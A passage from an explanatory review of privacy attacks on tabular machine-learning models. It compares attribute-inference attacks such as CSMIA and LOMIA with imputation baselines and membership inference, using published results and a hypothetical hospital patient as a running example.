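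CSMIA did less well on the marriage survey, where the attacker again wanted to know who had watched an X-rated film. Against a decision tree, it flagged 5,863 people, of whom 25.4% had said yes, compared with 19.8% of everyone in the table. Against a neural network, 22.6% of the people it flagged had said yes. Mehnaz and colleagues acknowledge that the neural network results were not much better than random guessing, but warn that some groups could still be at risk.

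The best evidence for Mehnaz and colleagues' original reasoning comes from a survey of 331 people about how they like their steak. The attacker tried to infer which of four age bands each person belonged to. CSMIA was right 47.1% of the time, while always guessing the most common band would have been right 28.1% of the time. For 75 people, the target model, a decision tree, predicted the true steak preference with only one of the age bands, and that band was correct for 72 of them. The tree correctly predicted 96% of the preferences it was trained on, compared with 34% for a neural network trained on the same answers. The tree had probably memorized many of the answers, which would explain why changing someone's age so often made its prediction wrong. But the table was very small, and Mehnaz and colleagues did not set aside any of it to test the attack on people outside the training data.

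Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, tested how the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the label affects the attack. They made 19 training sets from a census table, each with a different correlation between marital status and income, and trained a model on each. CSMIA's results improved steadily as the correlation rose from 0.2 to 0.9 in absolute value. A table of Texas hospital patients showed a similar trend from 0.3 upwards. A hospital can therefore expect attackers to guess HIV status more successfully if it is strongly correlated with readmission, even if the hospital's model hasn't memorized any patient's record.

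### LOMIA

If the hospital's web page shows only "likely" or "unlikely", the neighbour can still use case 1, which doesn't need confidence scores, but can't choose between the values in cases 2 and 3. Mehnaz and colleagues' label-only attack, LOMIA, handles those cases by learning from the people in case 1.

1. Query the model about many people in the training table, trying every value of the sensitive attribute for each person.
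2. Keep the people for whom only one value produces the true label, and assume that this value is correct.
3. Train a new classifier on these people to predict the sensitive attribute from their other features and true label.
4. Use that classifier to guess the value for everyone.

On the census table, step 2 kept 9,263 people, and the assumed marital status was correct for 7,254 of them, or 78%. The attacker can't tell which ones are wrong, so they train the new classifier on all 9,263. LOMIA's accuracy on the whole table was 70.1%, almost the same as CSMIA's. Rounding the confidence scores or adding noise to them would not stop LOMIA, because it doesn't use them.

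The new LOMIA classifier relied heavily on income, which accounted for 90.4% of total feature importance in the attack on the decision tree and 100% in the attack on a neural network. Against the neural network, LOMIA's results were identical to those of the rule that high earners are married and everyone else is single. This reliance on income also explains why LOMIA did just as well when Mehnaz and colleagues hid nine of the other features from it. They present this result as a sign that the attack is practical, and it is practical in that the attacker needs to know very little about each person. But guesses based only on someone's income can't reveal anything particular to that person.

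### What each attack requires

The main attacks differ in what the attacker has to know beyond the target's own row.

| | 2014 attack | CSMIA | LOMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible values of the sensitive attribute | yes | yes | yes |
| Target's true label | yes | yes | yes |
| Confidence scores | no | yes | no |
| Frequency of each value | yes | no | no |
| How often or how badly the model errs | yes | no | indirectly |
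| Other people's features and true labels | no | no | yes |

Frequencies are often easy to get. Medical studies commonly publish them, and the online service that hosted the survey models in 2015 displayed them beside each model, along with error rates. The main drawback is that relying on frequencies makes rare values hard to find, and the attacker may care most about those.

LOMIA's requirement is much harder to meet. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz describe the attack as needing the non-sensitive features of the entire target table. A company that already held most of the hospital's columns could run it, but the neighbour could not, because they know about Ruth and not about thousands of other patients.

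Some other attacks need auxiliary records, which are complete records of other people, including their HIV status. White-box attacks, for example, use them to find the parts of a neural network most closely related to the sensitive attribute, according to *Taipan* (2026). These records may be as hard to obtain as the hospital's own. An attacker who has them can also guess Ruth's status by imputation, without using the model.

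An attacker may also not know some of the target's non-sensitive features. CSMIA can try every possible value of those too, but the number of queries grows quickly. The census attack takes two queries per person if the attacker knows everything else. If the attacker also doesn't know the person's occupation or capital gains, it takes 3,360. Mehnaz and colleagues found little loss of accuracy in this case, but attacking the whole table would take 118 million queries, which would be expensive on a service that charges for each one.

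Researchers have since tried to reduce these requirements. *Model Inversion Attack with Least Information* (Dibbo, Chung and Mehnaz, 2023) reports an attack that assumes less knowledge than any earlier attack and performs about as well as the best of them. *Taipan* describes an attack called SDMIA in which the attacker needs to know only the possible values of each feature. The attacker queries the model with random rows and keeps those for which changing the sensitive value changes the prediction.

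### Why the attack suits tables

Trying every possible value works because a table column usually has few of them. HIV status has two in the hospital's table, VKORC1 has three versions, and CYP2C9 has six combinations. For a continuous feature such as age or weight, an attacker can divide the range into bands and guess the band. Each fact an attacker might want is also already in its own named column, so the attacker can change one and leave the others alone.

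Unlike a row in a table, a photograph has no single sensitive value for an attacker to guess. In the face-recognition models that Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart studied, each input had about 10,304 pixels, and each pixel could take any brightness between 0 and 1. One pixel reveals little about a person, and an attacker can't try every combination of pixels.

Large tables can also be difficult to attack because changing one feature among hundreds may barely affect the model's prediction. Mehnaz and colleagues say that attribute inference is not a realistic threat to such tables, and they tested only small ones, with no more than 14 columns in the census data. The hospital's table has four features, so HIV status could noticeably affect the prediction. A real readmission model with several hundred diagnosis and treatment codes might give the neighbour two almost identical scores.

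### Two attacks called model inversion

The 2014 warfarin paper called its attack "model inversion" because the attacker works backwards from the dose to the gene. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used the same name for a very different attack on face recognition. The attacker had no photograph of the person but knew their name, which was one of the model's labels. They started with a blank image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise the model's confidence in that name. For the simplest of the three models tested, the most skilled human judges could use the resulting image to pick the person out of a line-up with close to 95% accuracy.

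This second attack, class reconstruction, produces a typical example of the records that share a label. In a set of face images where each label is one person, a typical example can identify that person. But each label in a hospital's table covers thousands of people. Running the attack on "readmitted" might produce an elderly patient with several risk factors who matches nobody in the table, and the neighbour would learn nothing about Ruth.

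The shared name still causes confusion. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) gives "model inversion" as another name for attribute inference, and the MI in both CSMIA and LOMIA stands for model inversion. *Robust Privacy* (2026) distinguishes the two terms because an attribute attack recovers only part of a record. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022) distinguishes them by who is at risk. Attribute inference measures the risk to people in the training data, while model inversion measures the risk to everyone in the population the data came from. By that definition, most of the gain in the warfarin study counts as model inversion, and only the extra accuracy on the training patients is specific to attribute inference.

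Mehnaz and colleagues argue that the two attacks also have different causes. Class reconstruction works better on models that predict well, because such models have learned what typical members of a class look like. On the census table, CSMIA was more accurate on high earners, even though the model was worse at recognising them (62% correct) than low earners (94%). This is weak evidence, because 86% of the high earners were married, so guessing that all of them were married would have been almost as accurate as the attack.

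## Did the model leak the attribute, or could it be guessed without the model?

Suppose most people who take a certain drug take it for the same disease. A neighbour who sees the drug in Ruth's kitchen can probably guess her diagnosis correctly. If the neighbour also attacks the hospital's model and gets the same answer, the model may have added nothing to the guess. The link between the drug and the disease would hold even if Ruth had never been a patient there.

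An attack's success rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has leaked anything. On the census table, for example, CSMIA was barely more accurate than guessing that high earners are married and everyone else is single.

### How 80% accuracy can mean no leak

In each of the invented cases below, an attacker tries to work out which people on the drug have the disease, and is correct for 80% of the people in the training table.

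| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on people in the training table | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Attack on other people | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Same attacker guessing without the model | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Members minus non-members | 0 | 10 points | 0 |
| With the model minus without it | 0 | 10 points | 30 points |

In case A, 80% of people on the drug have the disease, and the attacker already knows this. They could guess "yes" for everyone and do just as well without the model, so the model has leaked nothing. In case B, the attack works better on people in the training table, which means the model has stored something about them. In case C, the attacker doesn't know how the drug and the disease are related, so without the model they could only guess at random. They learn the pattern from the model, and it helps them equally with members and non-members.

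The last two rows are the main ways to isolate a leak. One compares members with non-members, and Yeom and colleagues call the difference the attribute advantage. The other compares the attack with imputation, in which an attacker with the same background data fills in the missing value without the model. The two measures give different results for case C, and researchers disagree about whether it is a privacy problem.

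### Is a guess from statistics a breach of privacy?

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) responds to a working paper by Kenny and colleagues about the US Census Bureau's plan to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy. Kenny and colleagues had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with the protected data as with the 2010 census data, and they concluded that the protection might be inadequate.

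Bun and colleagues replied that this was how the protection should work. The predictions depend on how common a surname is in each ethnic group and on who lives in each area. A voter's prediction could change if they moved across the country, so it isn't really about that voter. Bun and colleagues compare this to learning that a 40-year-old man smokes and concluding that he has a higher risk of cancer. They argue that the studies behind that conclusion, which may be older than he is, did not violate his privacy, because otherwise science itself would count as a privacy attack.

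*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) similarly notes that if a researcher compares what can be learned about someone with and without a data release, every general fact in the release counts as a privacy violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer. Differential privacy avoids this by comparing what happens with and without the person's record.

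Others doubt that this is enough. *Personal privacy vs population privacy* (Cormode, 2011) showed that an attacker can accurately infer private attributes using a classifier built from differentially private data. *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Han and Wang) examines how much an attacker can learn about one person from other people's records, which differential privacy does not treat as a violation. According to *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022), the source of an inference makes no difference to the person it harms. It does affect what that person can do, because withholding their record does not protect them from inferences based on a general pattern.

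Bun and colleagues are right that such a guess doesn't expose anyone's record, but their smoking example involves a pattern that everyone already knows. If the hospital's model is the only source for a link between HIV and some combination of age, postcode and readmission, releasing the model lets the neighbour make a guess about Ruth that they couldn't have made before. Jayaraman and Evans also see a legitimate concern only when the attacker could not make the same inference from public information.

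### Comparing members with non-members

Yeom and colleagues define attribute advantage with a version of the membership game in which the attacker sees a record without its sensitive value and has to guess that value. The advantage is the probability of a correct guess for records from the training table minus the probability for records from the wider population.

Yeom and colleagues applied this measure to the 2014 warfarin attack. In the simplest version, a gene has two equally common variants, and the model's predicted dose differs by τ between them. The attacker picks the variant whose predicted dose is closer to the patient's real dose. They are right unless the model's error is larger than τ/2 in the direction of the other variant. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ for training patients and s for everyone else, then

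advantage = Φ(τ/2σ) − Φ(τ/2s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above the mean. The table uses invented standard deviations of 8 mg for training patients and 10 mg for others.

| Difference in predicted dose | Right about training patients | Right about others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mg | 55.0% | 54.0% | 1.0 point |
| 18 mg | 87.0% | 81.6% | 5.4 points |
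| 60 mg | 99.99% | 99.87% | 0.1 points |

When the gene has a very large effect on the prediction, the attacker guesses it correctly for nearly everyone, and the attribute advantage almost disappears. A low advantage therefore means only that being in the training table makes little difference to a person's risk. The attacker may still be able to guess that person's gene.

An attacker can inflate the measure by deliberately giving wrong answers about people who seem to be non-members. Yeom and colleagues accept this flaw because an attacker who can do this can infer membership, which is also a privacy loss.

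They also considered comparing the attack with the best possible guess by someone who knows the population perfectly but doesn't have the model. They preferred the original measure because a more accurate model would raise the alternative score even if it had only learned a general trend. However, general trends can push that score above zero only when the guesser's knowledge of the population is incomplete, as it nearly always is in practice.

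### Earlier attacks against imputation

Jayaraman and Evans built two tables to compare attacks with imputation. Texas-100X has 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals, and the model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 has 1,676,013 records from 2019, and the model predicts whether someone earns more than $90,000 a year. Each target model was a neural network trained on 50,000 records.

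The imputation method used another neural network, trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the other features. It was trained on complete records from the same population, none of which were in the target model's training data. The table shows how often each method was right.

| | Gender, census | Race, census | Gender, hospitals | Ethnicity, hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
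| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| CSMIA | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Imputation combined with model confidence | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

CSMIA did worse than always guessing the most common value in three of the four tests. The combined attack multiplies imputation's probability for each value by the model's confidence in the true label when the attacker enters that value. It did best in every test, but most of its accuracy came from imputation.

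Jayaraman and Evans's first conclusion is that earlier attacks reveal no more than imputation by someone with the same knowledge of the population. The results mostly support this, except for gender in the census table, where CSMIA beat imputation by four percentage points and the combined attack beat it by five. Results varied by less than one point between runs. But the comparison may have favoured the attacks, because they use the label, while imputation as Jayaraman and Evans define it uses the person's other features but not the label. The label here is income, which is related to gender, so some of the gain may have come from knowing people's incomes and not from the model.

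### Attackers with 5,000, 500 and 50 records

Average accuracy counts every correct answer equally, but revealing that Ruth has HIV would do more harm than revealing that another patient doesn't. Jayaraman and Evans therefore had the attacker pick, from 10,000 people in the training table, the 100 most likely to have a particular sensitive value. They scored the attack by precision, the share of those 100 who had that value.

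The sensitive values were Hispanic ethnicity in the hospital table (about 28% of patients) and Asian race in the census table (about 6% of people). The attacker had 5,000, 500 or 50 complete records of other people.

| | Hispanic: 5,000 | 500 | 50 | Asian: 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 62% | 39% | 24% | 91% | 25% | 55% |
| Black-box attack | 28% | 28% | 28% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
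| Black-box attack with imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% | 89% | 27% | 60% |
| White-box attack | 49% | 52% | 47% | 85% | 82% | 67% |
| White-box attack with imputation | 64% | 51% | 50% | 87% | 85% | 73% |

The black-box attack ranks people by the model's confidence in their true label when the attacker enters the sensitive value. On its own, it did no better than picking people at random. In the combined attacks, a small decision tree combines the attack's score with the score from imputation. Jayaraman and Evans examined one of these trees for the black-box attack and found that its output almost never depended on the target model's confidence.

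They also conclude that black-box attacks rarely reveal anything an attacker couldn't learn without the model. With 5,000 records, adding the black-box attack to imputation made no real difference. With fewer records it usually helped a little, but most of the gains were within the margin of error.

Imputation was erratic when the attacker had little data. In the census table, it did worse with 500 records than with 50. In the hospital table, imputation with 50 records did worse than picking people at random. Part of an attack's lead over imputation in these columns may therefore come from a poorly trained imputation model, and an attacker who trained it more carefully might close some of the gap.

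### Finding the attribute in a network's neurons

The white-box attack needs the model file. A neuron is one of the weighted sums inside a neural network, and its activation is the value it produces for a particular record. Some neurons have stronger activations for records with the sensitive value, and the attacker looks for those neurons.

1. Take complete records of other people, some of whom are Hispanic.
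2. Change everyone's ethnicity to "Hispanic", run the records through the network and note the activation of every neuron.
3. For each neuron, calculate the correlation between its activation and whether the person really was Hispanic.
4. Keep the ten neurons with the highest correlations.
5. Enter each target as Hispanic and take a weighted average of the ten activations, giving more weight to neurons with higher correlations. The people with the highest averages are the most likely to be Hispanic.

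In step 2, the attacker sets everyone's ethnicity to the same value because they will have to do the same for the targets, whose real ethnicity they don't know. Any remaining differences in the activations must come from the other columns. The best neuron in the hospital model had a correlation of 0.39 with ethnicity, where 1 would be a perfect match, so no single neuron reliably indicated a person's ethnicity.

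The white-box attack probably works with few records because the network has already learned useful combinations of features from its 50,000 training records. The attacker only has to choose among the network's 512 neurons, while imputation has to learn those combinations from the few records available. With 500 records, the attack reached a precision of 52% on Hispanic patients, compared with 39% for imputation. On Asian people in the census table, it reached 82%, compared with 25% for imputation.

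An attacker with 5,000 records gained little from the model on average, but Jayaraman and Evans also looked for individuals missed by imputation. In the hospital table, about 76 of the 10,000 candidates had a high white-box score but a low imputed probability of being Hispanic. About 39 of them were Hispanic. The same test on the census table found about four people, three of whom were Asian.

This is the basis for their third conclusion, that white-box attacks can reliably identify some people whom an attacker would miss without the model. "Reliably" seems too strong for the hospital table, where about half of the people flagged were not Hispanic. The attack found people whom imputation had ranked low, but the attacker couldn't tell which of the 76 guesses were right.

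Jayaraman and Evans then removed the 39 patients from the training data and retrained the model. If the model had memorized their records, the attack should have stopped finding them, but it still found about 23. It also found about 11 Hispanic patients it had not found before. The attack may have missed the other 16 because their records were removed, but the newly found patients show that retraining changes which patients it finds anyway. Jayaraman and Evans concluded that the attack was a kind of imputation, using patterns that the model had learned about the population.

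Their tests of a hospital model trained with differential privacy (ε = 1) support the same conclusion. The white-box attack had a precision of 49% on people in the training data and 48% on others, so membership made almost no difference. But an attacker with 50 records still reached 46%, compared with 24% for imputation. As in case C, the model leaked almost nothing when members are compared with non-members, but a good deal when the attack is compared with imputation.

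### When the attacker's data comes from somewhere else

An attacker may have many records that don't resemble the hospital's patients. Jayaraman and Evans tested this by giving the attacker 5,000 records from the smallest Texas hospitals, where about a fifth of patients were Hispanic. Imputation's precision fell from 62% to 44%, while the white-box attack's stayed at 49%. Records from the seven largest hospitals, where the share of Hispanic patients was close to the overall share, worked as well as a random sample.

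Kabir and colleagues made this problem central to their 2025 work on targeted attacks. They distinguish ideal imputation, in which the attacker's records match the training data in every relevant way, from practical imputation, in which they don't. They argue that attacks should have to beat only practical imputation, because an outsider is unlikely to have perfectly matching records. They compared the methods at guessing marital status in two census tables and sex in the hospital table.

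| | Census19 | Texas-100X | Older census table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSMIA | 62.6% | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| LOMIA | 61.2% | 61.5% | 70.6% |
| Ideal imputation | 65.4% | 59.3% | 74.5% |
| Practical imputation | 63.0% | 51.6% | 65.1% |

Practical imputation did much worse than the attacks on two of the tables but slightly better on Census19. Ideal imputation did better than both attacks on the census tables but worse than both on the hospital table.

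Imputation does worse when the attacker has poorer data. In the older census table, one marital status applied to 52% of people. When Kabir and colleagues gave the attacker records in which it applied to only 10% or 20%, imputation did worse than CSMIA and LOMIA, even with 5,000 records. But a sensible attacker would know that married and single people each make up far more than a fifth of adults, and could correct for the skew by giving more weight to records from the underrepresented group.

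Kabir and colleagues also tested a subtler mismatch that is harder to correct. They gave the attacker data in which marital status and income had the same correlation, about −0.44, in every occupation. This matched the overall correlation in the training data, but the real correlations ranged from −0.17 to −0.55 across occupations. CSMIA and LOMIA then beat practical imputation in three of the five occupations with the strongest correlations. Ideal imputation did about as well as the attacks in two of those three, so the attacks had mostly recovered a pattern that better data would also have shown.

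In their 2026 study, Kabir and colleagues again say that practical imputation does significantly worse than the attacks, but they report smaller gaps this time. CSMIA beat imputation by 0.6 points on Census19 and 3.7 on the older census table, but lost by 0.4 on Texas-100X. LOMIA did better, leading by 1.4 to 4.3 points. LOMIA inferred race correctly 71.6% of the time and imputation 67.6%, but imputation scored higher on a measure that gives every racial group equal weight.

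### Which baseline suits which attacker?

A health insurer may hold thousands of complete records of similar patients. For that attacker, ideal imputation is a fair baseline, and black-box access to the hospital's model would probably add little to what the insurer can already guess. The imputation model should also get every fact about the target that the attack uses, including whether she was readmitted.

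The neighbour has no such records and CSMIA doesn't need any, so it would be unfair to dismiss CSMIA because someone with 5,000 records could do better. But imputation from badly skewed records is too weak a comparison, because the neighbour can also use common knowledge and published statistics. In the older census table, guessing marital status from income alone was five points more accurate than practical imputation. CSMIA and LOMIA did about as well as that simple rule, so they could beat practical imputation without revealing anything an ordinary person couldn't have guessed.

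A partner who has the model file and 50 patient records is in a stronger position. The fair baseline is the best guess they could make from those records and published statistics without the model. The white-box results suggest that using the model could improve that guess considerably.

The right measure also depends on who is asking. If Ruth is deciding whether to let the hospital use her record, she needs to know the attribute advantage, because a general pattern will expose her to the same guesses whether or not she agrees. The hospital, deciding whether to release the model, also needs to know how much the model would improve likely attackers' guesses, because those guesses could harm people who have never been its patients.

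## How do the two attacks differ, and does one lead to the other?

A membership attacker starts with a whole record, and an attribute attacker with part of one.

| | Membership inference | Attribute inference |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | The person's record, including the label; for the strongest attacks, many similar records too | The rest of the record, usually including the label, and the possible values of the sensitive attribute |
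| What the attacker learns | That the record was probably in the table | A probable value for one column |
| When it is harmful | When being in the table reveals something new, such as treatment for addiction | When the value is sensitive and the attacker couldn't have guessed it as well without the model |
| Baseline | A guess from the prior, which is a coin flip in most tests | The same attack on non-members, or imputation |
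| Measure of success | TPR at a low FPR, AUC, or TPR minus FPR | Accuracy on members minus accuracy on non-members, gain over imputation, or precision |

A membership attacker does not always need the full record. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) describes an attack that fills in the unknown features and then tests the completed record. Records of other people may be harder to find. According to *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025), all known membership attacks can work from a population sample proportional in size to the training table. For the hospital, that could mean records of thousands of similar patients, whereas CSMIA needs none.

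### What membership reveals

If an addiction clinic trained a model on its patients' records, learning that Ruth's record was in the training data would reveal that she had been treated there. If the clinic treated HIV, it would reveal her diagnosis. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) points out that this is true even if no column mentions the condition. Deleting a sensitive column therefore doesn't always keep that information private.

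*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) counts an attack as harmful only if it significantly changes what the attacker believes about the person's attributes or their connection to something confidential. An attack on the addiction clinic's model meets this condition if the attacker had no reason to think Ruth had been treated. Suppose instead that the attacker found her record in a list of people recovering from addiction. Everyone on that list has had treatment, so learning which of them were in the clinic's table tells the attacker little more.

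### Does the standard test measure harm?

Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, object that standard membership tests measure only a harmless kind of discovery. These tests draw members and non-members from the same population. If the training data contains only people with lung cancer, the non-members have lung cancer too. A successful attack therefore reveals only which patients were picked at random, which isn't sensitive. They conclude that membership inference "does not measure privacy loss in any meaningful way".

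They are right that the test's TPR and FPR don't measure how much an attacker should change their mind about whether Ruth has lung cancer. But a real attacker doesn't have to choose targets from a list of lung cancer patients. Someone who knows Ruth's age, weight and smoking history, but not her diagnosis, would learn a lot by finding out that her record was in the table.

How much an attacker learns depends on how often the attack wrongly flags people without lung cancer, which the standard test doesn't measure. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 1,000 have lung cancer, and 500 of them are in the training table. The attack flags 10% of those 500 and 0.1% of the other lung cancer patients.

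| FPR among people without lung cancer | People flagged | Share of them with lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 150 | 34% |
| 1% | about 1,040 | 5% |

Before the attack, the chance that a random person in the town had lung cancer was 1%. A rise to 34% would be a serious disclosure, even though most of the people flagged wouldn't have the disease. The attacker would learn much less from a rise to 5%. The hospital can't assume that the false positive rate is the same for people with and without lung cancer, because the model was trained only on people who have it.

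A different test could measure the missing rate. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* describes a version of the membership game in which the training records and the target come from different populations. But lung cancer patients differ from other people, so an attacker might use the records alone to tell the two groups apart. The tester would have to compare the attack with the best guess possible from the same records without the model.

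The objection is strongest when the record itself contains the sensitive information. If the columns include tumour size, anyone who has Ruth's full row already knows that she has cancer.

Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that membership tests are useful because membership inference is the simplest meaningful privacy attack, and therefore the easiest way to spot a model that may have more serious problems, such as revealing whole training records. On this view, the tests are useful even when records were selected at random and revealing who was selected is harmless, because a model can reveal this only if it has kept some information about individual records. That information may or may not help an attacker learn anything else.

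### From attribute inference to membership

Yeom and colleagues studied the connection using two reductions, which are methods for turning one kind of attack into the other. To turn an attribute attack into a membership attack, the attacker needs Ruth's complete record, including her HIV status.

1. Hide her HIV status and run the attribute attack on the rest of the record.
2. If the attack returns the correct status, say "member". Otherwise, say "non-member".

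The TPR of this membership attack is the share of members whose attribute the attribute attack infers correctly, and the FPR is the corresponding share of non-members. The membership advantage therefore equals the attribute advantage. An attribute attack that is correct for 80% of training patients and 70% of other patients becomes a membership attack with a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 70% and an advantage of 0.10.

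This proves that attribute advantage can't exceed the advantage of the best possible membership attack. If the hospital knew that no membership attack could have an advantage above 0.05, it would have the same limit on attribute advantage. Running a few known attacks can't establish such a limit, because a better attack may exist. The limit also doesn't cover guesses from general patterns, which work equally well on members and non-members.

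### From membership to attribute inference

According to Domingo-Ferrer, the most obvious way to infer an attribute is to run a series of membership tests. The attacker fills in Ruth's row once with "positive" and once with "negative", tests both rows, and keeps the value from the row that the test identifies as a member.

Yeom and colleagues proved a result for a simpler version, in which the attacker tries only one value.

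1. Pick one of the m possible values at random and use it to complete the row.
2. Run the membership test on that row.
3. If the test says "member", answer with the chosen value. Otherwise, give no answer.

The attacker is right only if they happen to pick the true value, which has a probability of 1/m, and the test then says "member". This gives

attribute advantage = membership advantage / m.

The gap attack on the readmission model had a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 81%, a membership advantage of 0.16. An attacker who used it to infer HIV status, which has two possible values, would be correct for 48.5% of members and 40.5% of non-members, an attribute advantage of 0.08. For CYP2C9, which has six combinations, the same membership advantage would give an attribute advantage of 0.027.

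Even these small numbers overstate what the attacker learns about a particular patient. The attacker answers correctly for 48.5% of members, which is worse than guessing every answer by coin toss. The advantage comes entirely from giving no answer more often for non-members.

In an extreme case, a membership test might always detect whether Ruth was in the table but be unable to distinguish the two versions of her row. It would return "member" for both versions if she was in the table and "non-member" for both if she wasn't. The attacker would have an attribute advantage of 0.5, but their answer about any actual member would still be a random guess. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that a membership attack can reveal the HIV status of someone known to be in the table.

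Trying every value might work better, and Yeom and colleagues tested this. If several values passed the membership test, their attacker chose the one most common in the population. On data from 4,819 warfarin patients, this attack had a higher attribute advantage than the 2014 attack, which was designed for attribute inference. The difference was large when the model was heavily overfitted. On data from 2,416 Netflix users, none of the attacks could effectively infer whether someone had watched a particular film. The attacker could again decline to answer, and part of the gain on the warfarin data may have come from doing so for non-members.

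### Why near-copies cause trouble

In *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce these results on classifiers and found almost no attribute advantage, even when membership attacks worked well. They argue that membership attacks look successful because the non-members in most tests are very different from the members. But an attribute attacker has to distinguish Ruth's real row from a copy with one value changed.

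Zhao and colleagues call this harder task strong membership inference. The attacker receives either a training record or another record within a distance r of it, and must decide which one it received. For yes-or-no features, the distance is the number of features that differ, so a single hidden feature means a distance of 1. The advantage is again TPR minus FPR.

They proved that an attack can succeed at ordinary membership inference and fail completely at the strong version. In their proof, every record has one close neighbour with the same label, and the classifier gives any record near a training record the same label as that training record. An attacker who says "member" whenever the predicted label is correct has an advantage of at least ½ × (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of labels. That is 0.25 for two labels and almost 0.5 for 100. But the attacker has no advantage in telling a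 training record from its neighbour, because the classifier gives the same label to both.

The same thing can happen with Ruth. Suppose the hospital's decision tree has to separate her from the other elderly patients in N4, none of whom were readmitted. She is the only one over 90 and the only one with HIV, so the tree could separate her by age or by HIV status. The table shows the tree's confidence in "readmitted" for her real row and for a copy with the wrong HIV status.

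| Row | Tree that splits on age | Tree that splits on HIV status |
|---|---|---|
| 91, N4, F, positive (real) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 91, N4, F, negative (copy) | 1.0 | 0 |

A tree trained without Ruth would give both rows a confidence of 0, so a confidence of 1.0 is strong evidence that she was in the table. If the tree splits on age, both rows get 1.0. The attacker learns that Ruth was a patient but nothing about her HIV status, and if they choose the more common value, they wrongly answer "negative". If the tree splits on HIV status, only the real row gets 1.0, and the attacker correctly answers "positive".

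Zhao and colleagues also present a theorem that attribute inference is impossible without strong membership inference. This is too broad for their definition of attribute advantage, because an attacker can gain an advantage by making no guess about non-members. The claim is more convincing when the attacker already knows the target is in the table. If the attacker can't tell from the model which version of Ruth's row is real, they can only guess from statistics.

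### How large is the effect in practice?

Zhao and colleagues tested five membership attacks, mostly on neural networks. The data included location check-ins with 467 yes-or-no features and shopping records with 599. They made near-copies of training records by flipping randomly chosen features. On the location data, the loss attack had an AUC of about 0.7 at telling training records from near-copies when ten features differed, but it was close to chance (0.5) when only one to three differed.

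The contrast was clearest for random forests. On shopping data with 100 labels, a simple confidence attack on a random forest had an AUC of 0.998 in the ordinary membership test, but close to 0.5 for copies that differed in only one feature. Zhao and colleagues also retrained one of the attack models used against neural networks, including near-copies in its training examples, but it still couldn't recognise them.

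They then hid some features of each record and used three membership attacks to choose among the possible values. All of these attribute attacks targeted neural networks. The table gives the largest advantage that any attack achieved on the location or shopping data.

| Attacker's task | Largest attribute advantage |
|---|---|
| Get all 15 hidden features right | 0.007 |
| Get at least 8 of 15 hidden features right | 0.161 |
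| Get one hidden feature right | 0.092 |

The first task is very hard because 15 yes-or-no features have 32,768 possible combinations. The third task is closest to inferring Ruth's HIV status. The best result on that task came from shopping data with 100 labels. When the same data had only two labels, as the readmission model does, no attack had an advantage above 0.007.

More overfitting helped the attacker recover at least 8 of the 15 features, but not all 15. When Zhao and colleagues cut one dataset from 200,000 records to 20,000, the generalisation gap rose from 19 to 37 percentage points. The attacker's advantage rose from 0.026 to 0.118 for getting at least 8 features right, but stayed at about 0.005 or less for getting all 15 right.

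Warfarin models may be easier to attack because they predict a number. Zhao and colleagues point out that an exact dose gives the attacker more information than a class label. A predicted dose of 25 mg can make one version of a gene more likely than another, whereas the label "readmitted" fits many different patients.

The results of Zhao and colleagues support the conclusion that the attacks they tried add little on average for members of large tables with hundreds of features. This is narrower than their own conclusion that inferring exact attributes from a classifier is infeasible. An average advantage of 0.092 for one feature isn't negligible, and it could hide a much larger risk for a few people. Changing a single value can also sharply change a decision tree's prediction, as in the steak survey, where changing someone's age often made the prediction wrong.

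All the attacks they tested predate LiRA. An attacker with enough similar records could train one set of shadow models with Ruth's row marked "positive" and another with it marked "negative", then check which set behaves more like the hospital's model. This would directly test the difference that the older attacks missed. It would work only if changing that one value detectably changed the model, which wouldn't happen if the tree split on age in both cases.

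### From one value to whole records

In principle, an attacker could test every possible row and reconstruct the training table from those that look like members, which is the kind of serious leak Gaucher and colleagues had in mind. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, show that membership inference doesn't generally make reconstruction possible, but can if the attacker designs the population the training records come from.

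In their main result, the attacker has a list of n²/δ candidate records, where n is the size of the training table and δ controls the chance of failure. The membership test needs an FPR of around δ²/n² for every candidate. With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, that means a billion candidates and an FPR of one in ten billion. The attacker would then probably recover only training records, and the expected number would be roughly the test's TPR multiplied by 10,000.

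Membership attacks on real models are far less precise than that. Researchers often judge them at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, testing a billion candidates would produce about a million false alarms, and at most 10,000 of the flagged records would actually be in the training data.

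## How much do ordinary tabular classifiers leak on average?

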